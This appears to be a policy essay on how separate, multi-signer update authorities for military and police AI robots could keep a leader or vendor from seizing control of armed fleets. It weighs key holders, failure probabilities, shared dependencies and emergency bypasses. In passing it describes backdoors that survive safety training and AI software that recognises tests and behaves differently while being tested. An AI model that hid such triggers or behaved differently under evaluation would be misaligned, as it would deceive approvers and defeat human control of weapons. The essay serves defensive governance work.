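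Analysts can also run tests meant to use every line of a program, and ask what any unused line is for. This check doesn't help with a model, which may use nearly all its weights for every input. The manual counts data files as software and requires source code that people can understand, so model weights in the path of a critical signal would probably fail its rules and need an exception from the Safety Center.

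The Air Force's method of isolating critical software transfers better to AI systems. The Air Force allows continuous delivery for the rest of a nuclear weapon system if designers keep it separate from the critical software. Critical software may send status reports to the frequently updated part but may not accept any data or commands from it. Automated tests run on every release. The Safety Center can also demand a new analysis of unchanged critical software if enough changes have built up around it.

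An armed robot could have a similar arrangement. A small, readable program would control the firing circuit and require an operator's signed command. That program would go through the full independent analysis. The maker could then update the models for steering and target highlighting as often as it liked. A bad update to those models could still mislead the operator, but it could not fire the gun without the operator's command.

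The firing program can follow the rule against taking data from frequently updated software only while a person decides when to shoot. If a model chooses the target, the program has to accept the model's output. It could still enforce fixed limits, such as never firing outside a set area, but within those limits safety would depend on a model that nobody can fully check.

### Orders from the lawful commander

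Surety rules protect the chain of command from people who act without authority, but they do not prevent misuse by the president. The Department of Defense describes the president as "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons", and its standard against deliberate use exempts orders from competent authority. A system that carries out a reckless order from the president therefore meets the standard.

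People have sometimes tried to fill this gap informally. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, later said that in the last weeks of Nixon's presidency in 1974 he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal power to require this.

The software analysts' independence is limited in a similar way. If the developers and the analysts both work for the government, they may ultimately report to the same head of a major command or agency. One general could then pressure both, although the Safety Center reports through a different chain. The executive branch also controls the rules, since an under secretary of defense approved the 2024 instruction and a successor could replace it.

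If an army approved its AI models in the same way, independent analysts might catch an engineer who trained a model to obey a foreign government. But a president who wanted the model to put personal orders above the law could change the rules the analysts apply.

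## Separate update authorities for military and police AI

To restrain a leader who can change the rules for approving updates, a country could divide control of updates among bodies that no single person directs. The division would have two parts.

Under separate update authorities, the army, the police and guard units would each have their own approvers, signing keys and delivery channels. An army key could not approve an update for a police robot, because police robots would not carry the matching public key.

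Separation within a channel would give different people the jobs of writing each update, approving it and deciding when machines start using it. A programmer could then hide something in an update but not install it, and a commander who chose when to install it could not control its contents.

### Forethought's rules and where they stop

One of the rules that Forethought proposes for military AI gives some support to separate update authorities. Under this rule, command structures should ensure that "no single individual can control enough military AI systems to stage a coup". Orders could pass through several officers in the normal hierarchy, each in charge of a small group of weapons. Alternatively, an order to a large group could require approval from several senior officials, with more of them needed for a bigger change of objective, and a court might have a veto.

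The other rule is that "Military AI systems should not be developed using a single provider". Forethought says several manufacturers should build the weapons, so that no single one could subvert enough machines for a coup. Those manufacturers should also use AI from several developers, because otherwise one developer's model could plant the same flaw in every manufacturer's product.

These rules concern who gives orders and who builds the machines, and updates can undermine both. Suppose 20 lieutenants each command 30 robots. A general who wants to misuse all 600 robots has to win over all 20 lieutenants, but a single update that changed "obey your lieutenant" to "obey the general" would remove them from the chain of command.

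Separate update keys for each force, commanders' control over activation and a right to refuse updates go beyond Forethought's rules. Forethought is unsure which rules would work and accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of them. But it argues that many would-be plotters are opportunists who may never try if they never find an easy opening.

### Who should hold the keys

A good approver would understand the update, be able to refuse the head of government, and decide quickly. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three. The ratings below are rough judgements and would vary between countries.

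| Possible key holder | Competence | Independence from the head of government | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | High, if it employs engineers | Low | Hours to days |
| Commanders | High on operations, low on software | Low to medium | Hours |
| Legislature | Low | High if the leader's opponents control it, otherwise low | Weeks |
| Courts | High on law, low on software | Usually high | Days, or hours with a judge on call |
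| Independent agency | High | Medium, depending on who appoints and pays its staff | Days to weeks |
| Operating unit | High on whether the machine works | Low for one unit, but there are many units | Minutes |

Each holder could instead answer the question it is best placed to judge. An independent agency would check what the update does, the force's engineers would check that it suits their machines, and the unit would decide when to install it. A judge or an officer of the legislature would have to sign only if the update changed whom the machines obey, when they may use force, or who holds the keys. Such changes should be rare, so a delay of a week or two would matter less.

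This arrangement depends on sorting the updates correctly. A maker could describe new standing instructions as a bug fix, much as CrowdStrike classed its content files as data. The independent agency, rather than the maker, should therefore decide which updates need the extra signature.

The rules for appointing key holders matter as much as the choice of institution. If an agency has five board members with ten-year terms, and one term ends every two years, a head of government who serves four years appoints two of the five, too few for a 3-of-5 quorum. One who serves eight years appoints four, which is enough.

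Approvers should also decide separately. Davidson told AXRP that plotters sometimes call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each officer may conclude that the others support it. A quorum that met in one room, chaired by a minister, could be misled the same way. This would be harder if approvers reviewed the update in different buildings and learned one another's decisions only after making their own.

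### Outside approval of vehicle updates

An outside body already has authority over carmakers' software updates. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on 22 January 2021 and covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates. According to EUR-Lex, the European Union decided to add it to the requirements for type approval, the official decision that a new vehicle design meets the rules.

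The text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an online copy, sets out how this works:

1. A national authority assesses how the manufacturer prepares, protects and records its updates. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
2. The authority or a testing body tries out a vehicle of the type to confirm that the manufacturer does what its documents describe.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer works out whether the change affects anything that an approval covers. It records its answer, the vehicles it is targeting, and whether it sought approval.
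4. If the manufacturer changes the vehicle type in a way that the regulation covers, it notifies the authority, which can accept the change or ask for a new test report.

An update that affects no approval does not need the authority's consent, so the system can keep up with frequent releases. If the manufacturer's certificate lapses, existing type approvals remain valid, so cars already on the road stay approved. The authority can also check the manufacturer at any time. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, monitors manufacturers continuously and can withdraw a certificate early, according to its page *Software updates*.

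But the regulation assumes that manufacturers are mostly honest. The manufacturer first judges whether an update needs approval, and RDW relies partly on information the manufacturer provides. RDW also holds no signing key, so a manufacturer could send out an unapproved update and face the consequences later, which would be too late if the update had enabled a coup. In 2015, before the regulation existed, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel vehicles contained software that could recognise an emissions test and make the engine run cleaner during it. A maker of military AI could deceive an approver in the same way, with software that recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

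Military and police machines would therefore need a stricter version, in which they install only updates signed by the outside approver. Japan has also asked whether, in the vehicle system, authorities other than the one that granted an approval should be able to see the manufacturer's register of software versions, which remains unsettled, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. If the army and the police could not see each other's registers, neither would know that the other had refused an update as dangerous.

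### Three designs and four tests

Suppose a country has six forces with equal numbers of robots: an army, a navy, an air force, a national police force, a border guard and a presidential guard. It could have one authority whose single key covers every robot, one authority that needs signatures from three of five people, or six authorities with one key each. The table shows how many robots a bad update could reach under each design if nobody stages the rollout.

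| Test | One authority, one key | One authority, 3 of 5 | Six authorities, one key each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals one key | All | None | One sixth |
| A corrupt vendor hides a trigger in an update | All | All, unless a signer finds it | One sixth if each force has its own vendor, all if they share one |
| The head of government orders an unlawful update | All, if one official gives in | All, if three give in | One sixth for each official who gives in |
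| An honest update is faulty | All | All | One sixth |

Splitting control among six authorities limits the damage from one stolen key and makes losing the whole fleet very unlikely. It also makes losing part of the fleet more likely, because there are more keys to steal. If each key has a 10% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance of losing the whole fleet under a single authority is 10%. With six authorities, the chance of losing at least one force is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, and the chance of losing three or more is 1.6%. On average, thieves capture a tenth of the robots under either design.

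Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much force a coup needs. Davidson says 10% of forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. Each of the six forces has almost 17% of the robots, so capturing just one could be enough, which weakens the case for separation. Suppose that a plotter who captures three or more forces always succeeds, and that one who captures one or two succeeds with probability q. The risk with six authorities is then about 0.016 + 0.453q. The risk with a single authority is 10%, so six single-key authorities are safer only if q is below about 19%.

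They are never safer than one authority with a 3-of-5 quorum, whose risk is 0.86%. If each of the six has its own 3-of-5 quorum, the chance of losing at least one force falls to 5%, and the chance of losing three or more falls to about 1 in 80,000. This design is safer than the single quorum if q is below about 17%, but it needs 30 key holders.

The value of separation depends on whether the remaining forces act. In the AXRP interview, Davidson agreed that a third of the military would lose to two thirds who all knew they were on the same side. An authority that refuses an update because it looks unlawful should therefore tell the other five at once. Even if the forces are equal in size, the presidential guard's keys need the most protection, because the guard is stationed next to the government and the border guard is not.

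A corrupt vendor presents a different trade-off. If all six forces buy from one vendor and test its update separately, each with a 20% chance of finding a hidden trigger, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If each force has its own vendor, the trigger reaches only one force, but only one team looks for it and the chance of finding it drops to 20%. The forces could limit the trigger to one force and keep the higher chance of finding it if they bought different products and tested one another's. Teams that use the same testing tools will often miss the same trigger, so 74% is optimistic.

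An unlawful order from the head of government is the hardest test of separate update authorities, because the leader may be able to dismiss anyone who refuses. Suppose each official independently has a 50% chance of giving in. The leader would then gain control of the whole fleet half the time under either a single authority or a 3-of-5 quorum, since at least three of five officials would give in half the time. With six authorities, each controlling one force, the leader would gain all six forces only 1.6% of the time, but at least three 66% of the time.

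An approver whom the leader cannot dismiss makes a much bigger difference. If each force's update also needs the signature of its own outside approver, who gives in 10% of the time, the leader wins a given force 5% of the time and three or more forces about 0.2% of the time. The leader would then have to replace the outside approvers, which requires changing the law or openly breaking it, and either would be a clear sign to other people that something is wrong.

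Separation also limits the damage from a faulty update, because six forces that install different software on different days form a crude staged rollout. But six small engineering teams may each be less skilled than one large team. If each releases as many faulty updates as the single authority would, the country has six times as many failures, each affecting a sixth as many systems.

### How a shared component undoes the separation

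All the figures for six authorities assume that they fail independently. Consider what happens if they share one of these:

- A base model. Each force might fine-tune the same developer's model for its own robots. A backdoor in the original could survive in all six versions, as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. The six signatures would differ and the backdoor would be the same.
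- A cloud. Six authorities that store their models and build their updates on one company's servers depend on that company's administrators, and on any government that can give the company orders.
- A security agent. A program like CrowdStrike's Falcon may run on the approvers' own computers as well as the forces' machines, so one bad file could reach them all, as in July 2024.

If the six authorities each fail independently 10% of the time, the chance that all six fail together is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If they share one component that an attacker compromises 1% of the time, the chance rises to about 1%, ten thousand times as high. If they share a model, a cloud and a security agent, each compromised 1% of the time, it is about 3%. As with signers who share an employer, adding more authorities would not reduce that figure, so the country in effect has an unappointed single update authority.

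Forethought expects dependencies of this kind to arise naturally. If one AI developer is far ahead, most military systems may be built on its models, and hurried designers may reuse the same software in many of those systems. A few weaknesses could then expose most of them.

The forces could look for shared components by listing the suppliers of each robot's model, operating system, security software, cloud, satellite link, clock signal and signing hardware, then examining any name that appears on several forces' lists. The lists should also cover people, since two agencies with the same contractor may have the same engineer. They would still miss dependencies that suppliers do not disclose, such as two vendors that started from the same openly published model.

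Replacing a component is easier if the designers planned for it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that every military model deliver its output in a standard format, so that another model can replace it. They also propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design.

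Wei and Shu mainly want to protect the state from its suppliers. In their design, the state owns a control layer that chooses which model handles each task, keeps the logs and can restore an earlier version. If every force used the same control layer, whoever ran it could change which models all of them use, so each force would need its own. Wei and Shu suggest that allies share formats and rules instead of models, and the forces of one country could do the same.

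Another remedy is to duplicate a component instead of dividing it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states could trust a processor that enforces agreed rules on AI chips. Each of two blocs would build its own version, and the chip would lock if the two gave different answers. A robot could likewise have two signature checkers from different suppliers and lock if they disagreed. A backdoor in one checker could not approve a bad update by itself. But either supplier could stop the robot by making its checker disagree, so duplication protects the robot against alteration but adds a second way to disable it.

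### Objections

Requiring several authorities to approve each update could delay security patches, and Mandiant found that attackers take an average of five days to exploit a new flaw. Four approvers who each take a day would use four of those days if they worked one after another, but only one if they worked at the same time. They could also require fewer signatures for updates that reduce a machine's powers than for updates that add to them. Two signatures might be enough to switch off a vulnerable radio feature, but not to add a new way to select targets. The lower requirement could still cause some harm, because an update that appears to reduce a machine's powers may disable something it needs.

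**Approvers could deadlock.** If every approver must sign an update, any one of them can block it. Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem for the rules on AI chips, where the approvers might be rival states. They weigh full consensus, which protects best against abuse, against a supermajority, and they consider a baseline set of rules to fall back on. For robots, the obvious baseline is the last version that everyone approved. In a deadlock, the force would go without the improvement, but its machines would keep running. The harm grows with time, since an unpatched robot becomes easier to attack.

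**An approver could use the veto to win unrelated disputes.** A legislature might hold up every police update until the government gave way on its budget. If each of four approvers independently has a 5% chance of obstructing an update, a rule that all four must sign stalls 18.5% of updates. Requiring only three signatures cuts this to 1.4%, but a corrupt update then needs three accomplices instead of four. The country could keep the absolute veto for changes to whom the machines obey and use the three-of-four rule for repairs. Obstruction would be more embarrassing if vetoes expired after a week unless the approver published a reason, although a legislative majority that didn't mind the embarrassment could publish one every week.

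**Separate updates could make it harder for forces to work together.** An army drone that runs one version of a map or recognition system may misidentify a police robot that runs another. Problems with identification equipment contributed to a Patriot battery shooting down a British Tornado. Shared message formats and joint exercises would reduce the risk, and the forces could test new versions against one another's before activating them. They would still pay for duplicate engineers and test sites. A small country that cannot afford six authorities might settle for two or three, with the force closest to the government and the largest force under different ones.

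**A democracy needs unity of command.** An elected leader answers to voters for how the armed forces act, and officials who hold the update keys might frustrate lawful policy. The best reply is that the leader could still send the army anywhere the law allows, but could not change the rules that determine whose orders the machines follow. Davidson pointed out that under current American law it might be legal to program military robots to follow only the commander-in-chief, so a country that wants to limit its leader this way would probably need to legislate.

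The line between an order and an update is not always clear, however. A new target list is data that changes what a robot does, but a commander has to be able to send one in minutes. Instead of approving each change, the approvers could set limits in advance, such as the area, the types of target and the number of robots under one person's command, and let commanders change settings within them. A leader could then use the robots against protesters at home only if the limits already allowed it or if they were changed, which requires outside signatures. Forethought raises the more drastic possibility of banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

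The most practical objection is that updates will in practice go through the emergency bypass. Armed forces do have emergencies and will insist on a faster route, and an attacker will choose that route too. If ordinary updates need four signatures, urgent ones need two, and each signer is independently corrupt 10% of the time, the chance of a bad update is 1% through the urgent route, compared with 0.01% through the ordinary one. Time limits on emergency updates help against spies and slow abuses, but not against a coup that is over in two days.

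The machines should therefore limit what an emergency update can do as well as how long it lasts. They could accept an urgent update only if it returned them to an earlier approved version or switched off a feature. Anything else would need the full set of signatures. The machines could also count emergency updates and refuse a fourth in one year without extra approval. These limits would close the route to plotters, but engineers facing a new attack that no earlier version resists would have to wait for the ordinary approvers to sign.

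### Refusing an update, and running without one

A unit that could refuse updates would be the last barrier if every approver had failed. Regulation 156 covers some of the information a unit would need to decide. It requires vehicle manufacturers to be able to tell users, before installation, what an update is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable. But informing drivers gives them less control than asking their permission, and a commander would also need to consult someone who had seen the code.

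The right to refuse an update is of little use if refusing disables the robot. If a robot's licence lapses after 90 days unless it runs the latest version, a commander who refuses an update will lose the use of that robot. Licence renewal should therefore not depend on accepting updates, and the last approved version should stay valid unless the approvers revoke it for a stated reason.

A right to refuse updates would also protect a general who had seized a fleet, because he could refuse the update that removed his access. The defence against him therefore has to work without an update. Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control. The switch should be a simple, hard-coded mechanism that does not depend on an AI model behaving as its designers hoped.

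That switch creates the danger Davidson described, because somebody who could turn off five forces would need to control only the sixth. Aarne and Petrie consider letting rival blocs build the protective casing around each other's chips, but they doubt this would work for the processor that enforces the rules, since one bloc might use a flaw in its licensing to restrict the other's chips. Giving the army the police's off-switch would raise the same problem. It would be safer to give each force a separate switch that works only when two bodies outside that force use it together, and that disables only weapons, so that a disarmed robot could still carry the wounded.

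A machine also needs a safe state, a way of operating without unreasonable risk when something has failed. Regulation 156 requires vehicles that update over the air to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails. They may begin an update only if they have enough power to finish it or recover from it. For a car, stopping at the roadside is usually safe. For other machines the right answer depends on the work:

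- A supply robot with an out-of-date model can usually keep driving on a known route, perhaps more slowly.
- An armed robot can keep moving and reporting but hold its fire until an approved version is running.
- A police camera can keep recording but stop matching faces against a watch list.
- A drone in flight cannot simply stop, so it has to return or land.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls built into AI systems, limits a weapon's authority to a defined area, period and class of target. A disconnected weapon would lose its authority outside those limits, and an explicit order revoking that authority would trigger a hardware stop. The limits would restrain a general who cut his robots off from the network, since he could not extend them while disconnected, but they would also restrain loyal troops whom an enemy had jammed. Wei and Shu note that a system that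 always stops when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that carries on, but is brittle if nothing can replace the model. Someone has to choose between these risks before a crisis, and approving that choice gives as much power as approving an update.

### What exists today

Several pieces of this arrangement are already at work, but in different places and for different purposes.

| Piece | Where it stands |
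|---|---|
| Outside approval of a maker's update process | In force for road vehicles under Regulation 156 |
| Several signers for one release | Supported by The Update Framework; in use for the internet's root key |
| Independent analysts, with a separate pair to load the software | In use for US nuclear weapons |
| Several AI suppliers for one military | Under contract at the Pentagon, though not as a safeguard against coups |
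| Different update pipelines for different forces | Partial, where forces buy their own equipment |
| Outside signatures for changes to whom machines obey | Proposed only |
| A unit's right to refuse an update on legal grounds | Proposed only |
| Weapons whose authority lapses outside set bounds | Proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* |

The Pentagon gave contracts to several developers of large language models in 2025, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's Claude out of its systems, so the same department chose the suppliers and removed one of them. Forethought's rule about several providers would require someone other than the Pentagon to have a say in both decisions.

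Separation between forces is mostly accidental. The US Navy runs its own pipeline for mine-hunting drones, and most American police forces are local and buy their own equipment. Such forces can still choose the same supplier, and no law described here would stop all of them from doing so. As far as is publicly known, no country has given its army, police and guard units separate update keys to prevent a coup.
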